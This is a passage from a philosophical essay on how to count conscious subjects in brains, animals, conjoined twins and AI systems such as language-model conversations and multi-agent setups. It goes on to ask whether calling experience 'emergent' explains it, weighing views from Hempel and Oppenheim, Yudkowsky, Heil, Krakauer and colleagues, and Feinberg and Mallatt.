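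Kammerer denies that his rule is ad hoc. He says we should not attribute consciousness to something if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that if this is a general preference for simple, lower-level explanations, it could also rule out human consciousness, since cells might explain what people do. If it applies only to groups, it needs a separate justification. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. An army may land at a certain beach because that beach offers the clearest route to the capital, and explaining the landing through every soldier's motives would be far more complicated.

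Even if Kammerer is right, his rule does not show that the modules in a brain lack experience. A visual module can do its job without conscious thoughts about the person it belongs to, so the rule allows both the module and the person to be conscious. Only an unrestricted ban on one conscious subject containing another would rule this out, and unrestricted bans have the weakest justification.

### Subjects that don't come in whole numbers

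The discussion so far assumes that the number of subjects is always definite. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that it may not be. They use an example from Roelofs, in which someone joins two conscious brains by adding one neural connection at a time until there is a single unified subject. There are four possibilities:

- The number of subjects never changes.
- There were never any subjects.
- At some point, one more connection suddenly turns two subjects into one.
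- The number changes gradually, or is indefinite for part of the process.

Roelofs accepts the first option, and people who deny that consciousness exists can accept the second. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject both. They consider the third, sudden change, implausible because one connection makes almost no difference to what the brains do. Even the sudden freezing of water has intermediate stages when one looks closely enough. A defender of sudden change also has to say that no way of joining two brains ever produces an in-between case.

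An in-between case could be indeterminate, with no fact about whether there is one subject or two. It could also be intermediate, with a definite number of subjects that isn't a whole number. For example, if a workspace of size 1,000 produced no subject and one of size 2,000 produced exactly one, a workspace of size 1,500 might produce a definite fraction of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson claim only that at least one of these is possible.

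They apply the idea to a global workspace that serves two clusters of processes, A1 to A3 and B1 to B4. In a robot with such a workspace, for example, the A cluster might handle speech and the B cluster movement.

| Information | Processes that receive it | Share of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery | A1–A3 and B1–B4 | 100% |
| Words on a sign | A1–A3 | 43% |
| Slope of the floor | B1–B4 | 57% |
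| A crackling noise | A1 and B3 | 29% |

Workspace theory would suggest one subject if every item reached all seven processes, and two if nothing crossed between the clusters and each cluster was large enough to count as having a workspace. In the mixed case, the answer depends on how widely information has to spread before it is conscious. If it has to reach more than half the processes, the robot is conscious of the slope but not the sign, even though each item reaches the whole of one cluster. If it has to reach 85%, an item must reach at least six of the seven processes. The theory doesn't specify a threshold, and any exact figure looks arbitrary.

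One could instead treat each cluster as a separate workspace. One bundle of experiences would then contain the sign and the battery warning, and the other the slope and the battery warning. If each cluster makes its own copy of the warning, there are two similar experiences and two ordinary subjects. If the clusters share one representation of it, a single experience might belong to both bundles.

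The second possibility is an example of what philosophers call partial or intransitive unity. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel illustrates it with someone on a wet park bench who sees trees (experience A), feels damp (B) and remembers when the trees were smaller (C). Normally the person experiences all three together. Under partial unity, A is unified with B, and B with C, but A is not unified with C. There is something it is like to see the trees while feeling damp, and to feel damp while remembering, but nothing it is like to see the trees while remembering.

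If a subject is a maximal bundle of unified experiences, this case contains two subjects that share an experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson show why counting this way can mislead. If two alien brains each had a million experiences of their own and shared only the faint sound of a distant motor, they would plausibly be two subjects. Now suppose they share a million experiences, but a green dot on the left is not unified with a red dot on the right. There are still two maximal bundles, but they seem more accurately described as one subject with a very slight division. If the first arrangement gradually turned into the second, neither description would fit the cases in the middle.

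### Whether partial unity is conceivable

Many philosophers find partial unity inconceivable. When they try to imagine experience A unified with B, and B with C, but not A with C, they imagine either all three together or two separate people. Dainton and Bayne have both made versions of this objection, and some philosophers conclude that partial unity is impossible.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the test is contradictory. People would have to imagine A, B and C together in one unified act, while also imagining that A and C are not together. Nobody could do that even if partial unity were common. Similarly, nobody can imagine what it is like to have one person's taste of tea together with another person's experience of a sonata, but both experiences can exist. A creature with a partly unified mind might be able to imagine partial unity, using an imagination that was also only partly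 unified.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it isn't evidence that partial unity occurs. The case for partial unity rests on the gradual series, which assumes that subjects depend on brain organisation in a way that rules out sudden jumps. Someone who believes in basic psychophysical laws can question this assumption. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention an argument that reality contains no vagueness at its most fundamental level, so phenomenal unity cannot be vague if it is fundamental. They note that this would rule out indeterminate unity but not unity that comes in definite degrees. The argument would also allow a law with a sharp threshold, however arbitrary the threshold looked.

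### Octopuses and the Hogan twins

Split-brain patients are the best-studied candidates for partial unity, but the octopus is another. It has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms. An arm can still make normal reaching movements after researchers cut its connection with the brain. The brain has some control too, because octopuses can learn to guide an arm by sight through a maze to food. These experiments show that control is divided, but they do not show that an arm feels anything. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether an octopus is one conscious subject or nine, and no behavioural evidence has yet settled the question.

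Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of neural tissue connects their thalami. They have different personalities, and according to their family, each can report some of what the other senses. In a 2011 article for The New York Times Magazine, Susan Dominus wrote that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, had tried to scrape it off her tongue while only Krista was eating it. The article also describes an early test in which flashing a light in one twin's eyes produced a response in the visual area of the other's brain.

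The anatomical connection between the twins is well established, but most of the evidence about their experience is anecdotal. For this case, Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite a television documentary, Dominus's article and two philosophy papers, none of which is a controlled study of what the twins can report. Families may remember striking coincidences and forget failures, and because the twins are always together, each has many ordinary ways to learn what the other is tasting or seeing. Proper tests would have to exclude such cues, which are also at issue in the dispute about cross-cueing in split-brain patients.

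If such tests confirmed the family's account, the twins might share a single experience of the ketchup, or the same signal might cause a separate experience in each of them. They would give the same reports either way. Only a shared experience would make them overlapping subjects, so even excellent evidence that information crosses between the twins would not settle whether they overlap.

### Candidates for a subject in an AI system

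Artificial systems can be connected in many more ways than animals can. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a computer that orbits a planet and exchanges signals with 200 robots on the surface. They assume that computers can be conscious. There is one mind if the robots only relay what their cameras record, and there are 201 if the computer and the robots each think for themselves and just exchange messages. In intermediate cases, the robots and the computer jointly settle what they perceive. For example, sixteen robots judge a field of flowers to be 50% blue and four judge it to be 70% blue, so the computer adopts a weighted average of 54% and sends it back to all of them. With fast enough links, there may be no definite answer to whether this is one mind reflecting or many minds talking.

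Current language models raise a different problem, because it is unclear what the candidate subject is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several answers. Suppose model M begins three conversations. The first two run on the same chip. In the second, the model changes partway through from a helpful assistant to a villain. The third begins on another chip and then switches to model N on a third chip, but the assistant persona stays the same throughout.

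| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| A model | 2 |
| A chip running a model | 3 |
| A model's part in one conversation (a "virtual instance") | 4 |
| A whole conversation, even if the model changes (a "thread") | 3 |
| A stretch of a virtual instance with one persona | 5 |
| A persona of a given model, across all its conversations | 3 |

Chalmers prefers threads because they last as long as the conversation does. Beckmann and Butlin think virtual instances and the two views based on personas are the best candidates. They count minds by beliefs, desires and similar states, without assuming that these minds would be conscious. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that they regard the evidence as preliminary.

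Part of the dispute is about what connects one step of a conversation to the next. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Jonathan Birch argues that hardly anything links successive steps except the transcript and the use of the same model, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also reuses its internal processing of earlier tokens. In a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the step at the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links. Birch could answer that the model can recompute all this from the transcript, so the links add no new information. Whether the links make the steps parts of one mind then depends on whether it matters how that information reaches each step, as well as what the information is.

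Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a computer can also pause for any length of time between two tokens without changing the model's output. An animal's brain cannot pause like this while the animal is dealing with the world. Because each step depends on the conversation so far, he does not infer that any experience the model had would last only an instant.

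Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts, but this is a poor reason to count several subjects in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the experts all read from and write to the same stream of activity, and that every token passes through the same attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. Routing changes some of the parameters used for each token but leaves the main paths of information in place.

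### One name for many causal centres

Counting subjects is even harder when a model works with tools, stored memories and other models. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and send out smaller agents, and one of them breaks the law. Arbel and colleagues want to know how many actors there are so that courts can hold the right ones responsible. They propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and people would own. The law can draw such boundaries for practical reasons, but they wouldn't show where one subject ends and another begins.

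Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, argues that a single conversational name can hide many causal centres. One component may propose an action and another carry it out, while a database stores the memories and a newly started process writes the next sentence containing "I". Khadangi uses the term "interface compression" to describe how all of these appear to the user as one character.

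Finding every supposed ingredient of consciousness somewhere in a set of modules would not show that the set contains one subject. Researchers checking a system against a list of features associated with consciousness might find memory in the database, planning in one model and self-monitoring in another, but it does not follow that any one thing has all three. Inferring that would be the same logical mistake as concluding that, because everyone in a town has a mother, one woman is the mother of them all. This holds whatever theory of consciousness one prefers, and it applies to brains too.

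Khadangi also proposes a criterion for finding the boundaries between subjects. A candidate subject is a continuing physical process whose own choices alter the conditions under which it later chooses. To test whether two regions are one candidate or two, one would block their influence on each other. If each still met the criterion alone, there would be two. Khadangi accepts that a single organism might therefore contain several subjects, and conjectures that every process meeting the criterion has at least minimal experience.

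Experiments on small language models show how hard it would be to confirm this proposal. When Khadangi searched three models for the layers that carried the effects of a choice, the results depended partly on how the search grouped the layers. The sets found with different groupings overlapped by an average of 64% to 71%. In another test, Khadangi saved a model's state, ended the process and continued from the saved state in a new one. In all 12 trials, the new process exactly matched the calculations the original would have made. The theory still treats the new process as a different candidate, because the physical chain of causes was broken. Neither process's answers could show whether one subject had ended and another had begun.

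## Whether calling experience emergent explains it

People who call experience emergent often intend this as an explanation. Critics reply that the word explains nothing, and some add that it is only a label for something unexplained.

### The charge of emptiness

In *Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and facts about the case. They wrote that explanatory power "never resides in a concept", and they objected to biologists who explained life by a vital force, because nobody had laws for that force's strength or effects. A gravitational field is just as invisible, but physicists have laws that give its strength and its effect on moving objects.

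They then argued that calling a property emergent means little until the speaker specifies three things:

- The parts. Adding up the volumes of the bricks gives the volume of a brick wall, but adding up the volumes of its molecules does not.
- The facts about the parts that one may use. Two 1.5-volt batteries supply 3 volts when connected end to end and 1.5 volts when connected side by side, so their separate voltages are not enough.
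- The theory. A solution of sarcolactic acid rotates polarised light. Someone who knows how the atoms are arranged can predict this only with a law that links such arrangements to rotation.

On their definition, a property is emergent relative to these three choices if nobody can deduce it from the permitted facts with the permitted theory. The permitted facts have to be limited, or no property would be emergent. As their friend Kurt Grelling had pointed out, if the facts about hydrogen include that it forms a liquid with oxygen, anyone can deduce that water is liquid.

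On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, a property can stop being emergent when theories improve. Broad had claimed that chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying samples of it. Hempel and Oppenheim answered that in 1871 Mendeleev used the periodic table to predict the element germanium and the properties of several of its compounds, 15 years before it was discovered. They concluded that to call the mind emergent is to say that present theories cannot derive psychological phenomena from facts about cells and molecules. Calling the mind emergent in this sense identifies a gap in knowledge but does not explain those phenomena.

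A strong emergentist can accept that emergence is relative to a theory and a set of facts, but choose them differently. If Chalmers is right about experience, it would remain emergent even with better physics. But this makes emergence even less of an explanation. In *Brute Facts about Emergence*, Symons (2018) argues that if there are emergent properties, some of their features must be brute facts, because what came before cannot entirely explain a property that is genuinely new.

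In *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) objects to the noun "emergence" but not to the phrase "emerges from". He sees nothing wrong with saying that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because quantum electrodynamics describes those interactions in detail. Someone told only that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon can make no new predictions about minds, yet may feel that intelligence has been explained. Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from such sentences, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether we learn any less about how the phenomenon behaves.

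The philosopher John Heil (2025), in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, adds that people don't agree on what the word refers to. People who disagree about causation can at least point to the same examples of it, but rival accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different things. According to the article's introduction, those who invoke emergence are "mistaking gaps in explanation for gaps in reality".

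Heil's earlier paper, *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023), criticises the philosopher Jessica Wilson's account of emergence. Wilson (2024) explains in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* that emergent things depend on their physical basis but are partly autonomous from it, in what they are and in what they cause. Heil sets out the sceptics' alternative in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Is “emergence” — materialism’s bandaid — bad science?* On this view, the parts of a tomato or an animal change one another, and the whole has powers that no part has, but the whole is nothing over and above those parts, organised as they are.

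Heil's 2025 article deliberately leaves consciousness aside, but other writing applies the charge to it, including the introduction to *The problem with emergence*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Derek Cabrera. Nobody has a serious argument that a full account of a tomato's organised parts would leave something out, but Chalmers has such an argument about experience. His argument may fail, but he isn't simply mistaking ignorance for a discovery. The words "organised parts" also explain nothing until someone describes the organisation.

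### What the word rules out

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is that "emergent" conveys information even without a model. *The Reality of Emergence* (DragonGod, 2017), a post on the forum LessWrong, defines an emergent property as one that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and that no part has to any degree. It compares "emergent" with "recursive". Quicksort, a method of sorting a list, is recursive because it splits the list into shorter lists and sorts each the same way. Someone who learns only that quicksort is recursive cannot yet write the program, but has fewer possibilities to search through.

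Similarly, someone who calls experience emergent in this sense rejects the view that every neuron has a little experience and the view that a soul supplies it from outside. They also reject Lacalli's proposal that small modules each generate some experience, at least if they count those modules as the parts. Each of these views has supporters, so denying them is informative.

But the definition is too broad. One comment on DragonGod's post points out that, on this definition, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of a brain, because no neuron weighs that much. Another reader defends the concept by arguing that it is useful to know when an ability depends on how parts interact. For example, a better processor won't help a computer run Windows if it doesn't fit the socket. This is good advice, but the prediction about the processor comes from knowing about sockets rather than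 from calling the ability emergent.

The comparison with recursion also has limits. A programmer can check whether an algorithm is recursive by reading the code, and then use that to calculate how the running time grows with the length of the list. Calling experience emergent doesn't allow a similar calculation. DragonGod says it does predict that individual neurons are not conscious to any degree. But no instrument detects experience in a neuron, and a panpsychist would expect the same results as DragonGod from every experiment on one.

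In 2009, Yudkowsky complained that each defender of the word "emergence" gives it a different meaning. He was answering the programmer Eric Raymond, who took calling intelligence emergent to mean that it could not be explained in terms of neurons and their subsystems alone. The Game of Life shows that Raymond's definition differs from DragonGod's, though DragonGod considers them equivalent. A glider's travel is emergent on DragonGod's definition because no cell travels across the grid, but not on Raymond's, because the cells and their rule explain it completely.

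### A pattern shared by many systems

The word might still be useful as a name for something that gases, flocks and brains have in common. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say what that is. Anyone who claims emergence must identify large-scale variables that predict how the system behaves and make the small-scale detail unnecessary. They say that such variables "screen off" the detail. In the ideal case:

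P(future | large-scale variables and small-scale detail) = P(future | large-scale variables)

An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as the water's mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule.

Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard for claims of emergence in systems that have evolved or learned. The parts of such a system have been adjusted individually, so the whole may perform impressively without any new organisation. Anyone claiming emergence must therefore describe the local mechanism as well as the large-scale result. For example, on a test of three-digit addition, a language model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Other researchers called this jump emergent. Krakauer and colleagues reply that researchers must also look inside the network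 for a reorganisation that permits a simpler description.

Brains also evolve and learn, so the stricter requirement applies to them. Krakauer and colleagues regard everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a successful large-scale theory, because it lets people predict one another while ignoring most of neuroscience. What a person is aware of could also be a useful large-scale variable. If we know that the reader in the garden has noticed the phone, we can predict that they will mention it, remember it and perhaps get up, whichever neurons are involved. Functional unity could therefore meet the requirement. It is harder to show that phenomenal unity does, because the variable would predict the same behaviour whether or not any experience came with it.

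Krakauer and colleagues require a shorter description that still predicts the system's behavior, while Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires that there be no shortcut to simulating every part. In the Game of Life, a lone glider meets the first requirement and fails the second, and the long-run fate of the R pentomino does the opposite. This supports Heil's complaint that the accounts concern different things. Even so, a researcher who names the large-scale variables has made a claim that others can check, whatever it is called.

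### Consciousness as ordinary biological emergence

Feinberg and Mallatt make the fullest case that experience needs no special kind of emergence. They list six features of emergent systems in general: many interacting parts, functions that no part has alone, a hierarchy of levels, two-way connections, constraints on what the parts can do, and more than one route to the same result. They then describe three stages in evolution (life, simple nervous systems and conscious brains) and argue that conscious brains have the six features to an extreme degree. For instance, vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods evolved complex brains independently, which gives three routes to consciousness. They conclude that consciousness differs from other emergent properties in degree but not in kind, and that the size of the difference creates a false impression of an explanatory gap.

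This account has much more content than the word "emergence" alone. On this account, for example, a roundworm is not conscious because it only reacts to what it senses. When it loses a trail, it searches without a target, whereas an animal with a mental map can find its way without a stimulus to follow.

The argument's weak step is the move from the six features of emergence to experience. Feinberg and Mallatt also count the solar system and the weather as emergent, so having the features is not enough for experience. Increasing them should produce more of what interactions between parts are known to produce, such as flexible behaviour, but it is disputed whether experience is one of those products.

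Feinberg and Mallatt explain the personal character of feelings by the fact that every organism has its own body and life processes. But a person's digestion is also their own, and it need not feel like anything. Feinberg and Mallatt accept that life fills only part of the explanatory gap, and they argue that the special features of complex brains fill the rest.

Feinberg and Mallatt also discuss Broad's thought experiment about an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows everything about ammonia and the nervous system but has never smelled anything. They agree that the archangel would not know what ammonia smells like. They attribute this to an "experiential gap" between describing a state and being in it, which is compatible with everything being physical. But Broad made the stronger claim that the archangel could not predict that there would be any smell at all. The experiential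 gap does not obviously explain this, since people can often predict that something will happen without undergoing it themselves.

In *Neurobiological emergentism*, Feinberg (2025) divides the explanatory gap into two problems: why experience is personal, and why a brain state feels one way and not another. He argues that ordinary biological emergence can resolve both. But his answer to Broad still assumes that complex neural hierarchies produce feeling, which is what Broad's archangel could not derive.

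### Four tests of an explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim's standard of derivation from laws does not suit all of biology, where explanations often describe a mechanism. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver argues that a mechanistic explanation identifies the relevant parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Researchers can check whether a part is relevant by interfering with it and watching the whole, and by changing what the whole does and watching the part. Craver also warns that filler terms such as "process" and "encode" can hide the fact that nobody has described the mechanism; "emerge" can be a filler term too.

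Combining these standards with Yudkowsky's exercise gives four tests:

1. Deletion: what remains of the explanation without the word "emergent"?
2. Derivation: can one work out the property from the account of the parts?
3. Intervention: does the account say what would change if someone altered the system?
4. Contrast: does it say why this system has the property and another lacks it?

The intervention test requires more than accurate prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle by hand does not cause one. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, make the same distinction when they ask whether consciousness has effects within a system. They argue that a large-scale pattern may seem to act on its parts when it only helps to predict what those parts do.

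The table applies the tests to five explanations.

| Explanation | Deletion: what remains | Derivation | Intervention | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pressure from moving molecules | The whole explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flocking from steering rules | The whole model | Yes, by simulation | Yes | Yes, if real birds follow the rules |
| Reportable access from a global workspace | Competition, ignition and broadcast | In outline | Yes | Mostly, but without an exact threshold |
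| Unity from integrated information | The calculation of φs | Only if one accepts the theory's identity | Yes, but not yet calculable for brains | Yes, but hard to check |
| "Experience emerges from complexity" | "Complex systems have experience" | No | No | No |

An explanation can pass all four tests and still be false. The tests show only whether someone has offered an explanation.

### A gas and a flock

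Hempel and Oppenheim used the behaviour of gases as an example of something successfully explained by its small parts, and gas pressure shows what a full derivation looks like. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces at speed v between opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. Each collision reverses the molecule's motion and transfers momentum of 2mv to the wall. The molecule returns to the same wall after a time of 2L/v, so its average force on that wall is 2mv ÷ (2L/v), or mv²/L.

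The pressure is the total force from all N molecules divided by the wall's area, L². On average, only a third of a molecule's squared speed comes from motion in any one of the three dimensions, which gives:

Pressure = N × m × average squared speed ÷ (3 × volume)

A cubic metre of air contains about 1.2 kilograms of molecules, which move at roughly 500 metres per second at room temperature. The formula gives 1.2 × 500² ÷ 3 = 100,000 pascals, close to normal atmospheric pressure.

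The same formula passes the intervention test, since it implies that halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure. It also explains contrasts, such as why a box of nitrogen and a box of hydrogen with equal volumes, temperatures and numbers of molecules have the same pressure. Nitrogen molecules are 14 times heavier, but their average squared speed is 14 times lower. Calling the pressure emergent would add nothing to these explanations.

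Krakauer and colleagues cite a local mechanism for flocking, the rules by which birds avoid, match and stay near one another. Flocking has no short formula like the one for pressure, but a programmer can give the rules to simulated birds and watch a flock form. The programmer can also change a rule and see what happens. For example, the simulated birds that did not avoid one another circled together. The rules also show why people crossing a station in different directions do not form a flock, since they don't match one another's direction.

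A simulation shows how flocking could arise. Researchers need evidence that real starlings respond to their neighbours as the simulated birds do before they know that it explains real flocks. Craver distinguishes between how a mechanism might work and how it does work, and this distinction applies equally to models of the brain.

### The two theories of consciousness

Workspace theory explains reportable access well. If information reaches the modules for speech, memory and movement, and those modules work normally, it follows that the person can report the information, remember it and act on it. This derivation is only an outline, because nobody has derived a particular report from the activity of neurons.

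The theory also makes clear predictions about interventions. Blocking the long-range neurons or occupying the workspace with another task should prevent report but leave local processing intact. As for contrast, the reader notices the phone but not the adjustments that keep them upright because, on this theory, only information about the phone is broadcast. The table gives the theory a qualified pass because it doesn't specify exactly how many modules the information must reach. The Cogitate experiment found no ignition when pictures disappeared, which is evidence about whether the theory is true but doesn't affect these verdicts.

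All this concerns access. The theory passes the derivation test for experience only for those who agree with Dehaene and Naccache that explaining access leaves nothing more to explain.

IIT doesn't need the word "emergent", because it relies on an identity between experience and cause–effect structure. The theory's calculation only describes a network, so we need that identity to derive which units of a small network have one unified experience.

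For interventions, IIT predicts which cuts should divide a complex, but nobody can do the calculation for a human brain or directly observe whether an experience has divided. IIT gives the most precise answers to the contrast test. Some are hard to believe, such as that certain grids are conscious, to which Aaronson objects, but their implausibility doesn't mean that IIT fails to explain.

### Complexity alone

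The claim that experience emerges from complexity can be read in two ways. It could mean that some arrangement of about 100 billion neurons is conscious, which hardly anyone denies. Or it could mean that almost any system becomes conscious once it is complex enough, in which case making a network bigger or denser would be enough to make it conscious. People can defend the first reading when challenged and rely on the second at other times.

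Deleting the word "emergent" leaves the statement that complex systems have experience. This loses the suggestion that the parts lack experience, so the word does have the content DragonGod claims for it. But the remaining statement doesn't describe a mechanism by which complex systems produce experience.

The statement fails the other tests because it doesn't define complexity. If complexity is the number of neurons, the cerebellum should contribute more to experience than the cortex. If it is the number of connections, losing 90% of the corpus callosum should have affected BT more than it did. Someone could adjust the definition to fit each case, but the explanation would then come from the definition. The perturbational complexity index, φs and Luppi's measures of synergy are attempts to define complexity, but each measures something different.

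### Where the tests are in dispute

The derivation test is the most controversial one to apply to experience. Hempel and Oppenheim noted that the kinetic theory of gases needs principles connecting large-scale quantities with small-scale ones, such as the principle that temperature corresponds to the average energy of molecular motion. A defender of weak emergence could say that experience needs such a principle too and that it is unfair to ask for more. Opponents reply that temperature is defined by what it does, such as making heat flow from hot things to cold ones, and physicists can show why molecular motion does those things. A similar argument for experience would require defining it by what it does, as functionalists propose but their opponents refuse to do.

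The philosopher Joseph Levine raised this difficulty in 1983, in a passage that Feinberg and Mallatt quote. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, nothing about the firing makes it fit pain better than some other feeling, and how pain feels becomes a "brute fact". Identity theorists can answer that identities need evidence, not explanation. It makes sense to ask how we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but not why he was. IIT's proponents could say the same about experience and cause–effect structures. But evidence for that identity is hard to get, because a psychophysical law that merely links the two would predict the same experimental results.

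One could also relax the test by accepting psychophysical laws as part of the theory. By Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, deriving an experience from such a law and the state of a brain would explain the experience, just as deriving an orbit from the law of gravitation explains the orbit. Experience would then no longer be emergent relative to the enlarged theory. Chalmers would accept such explanations, but they would not explain why the law holds.

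The intervention test has a different problem, which is that nobody can measure experience the way an experimenter can warm a gas and measure its pressure with a gauge. An experiment can show that blocking a pathway stops someone from reporting a sound, but concluding that the experience stopped requires further assumptions.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi respond by treating the hard problem as a constraint. They think any viable theory must account for subjective experience, even if no experiment can fully check the account. The hard problem is the first of their seven questions for a theory of consciousness. The others concern the self, causation, levels of consciousness, function, contents and whether the theory applies to different kinds of system. They place integration under contents, so a theory could explain how sights and sounds are combined without answering the first question.

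Contrasts are also hard to check when they involve systems that cannot report whether they have experiences. In 2025, Feinberg added velvet worms, soft-bodied relatives of the arthropods, to the three groups of animals that he and Mallatt had considered conscious. Anatomists can establish whether velvet worms have the relevant features, but that would confirm the contrast only if animals with those features do have experiences.
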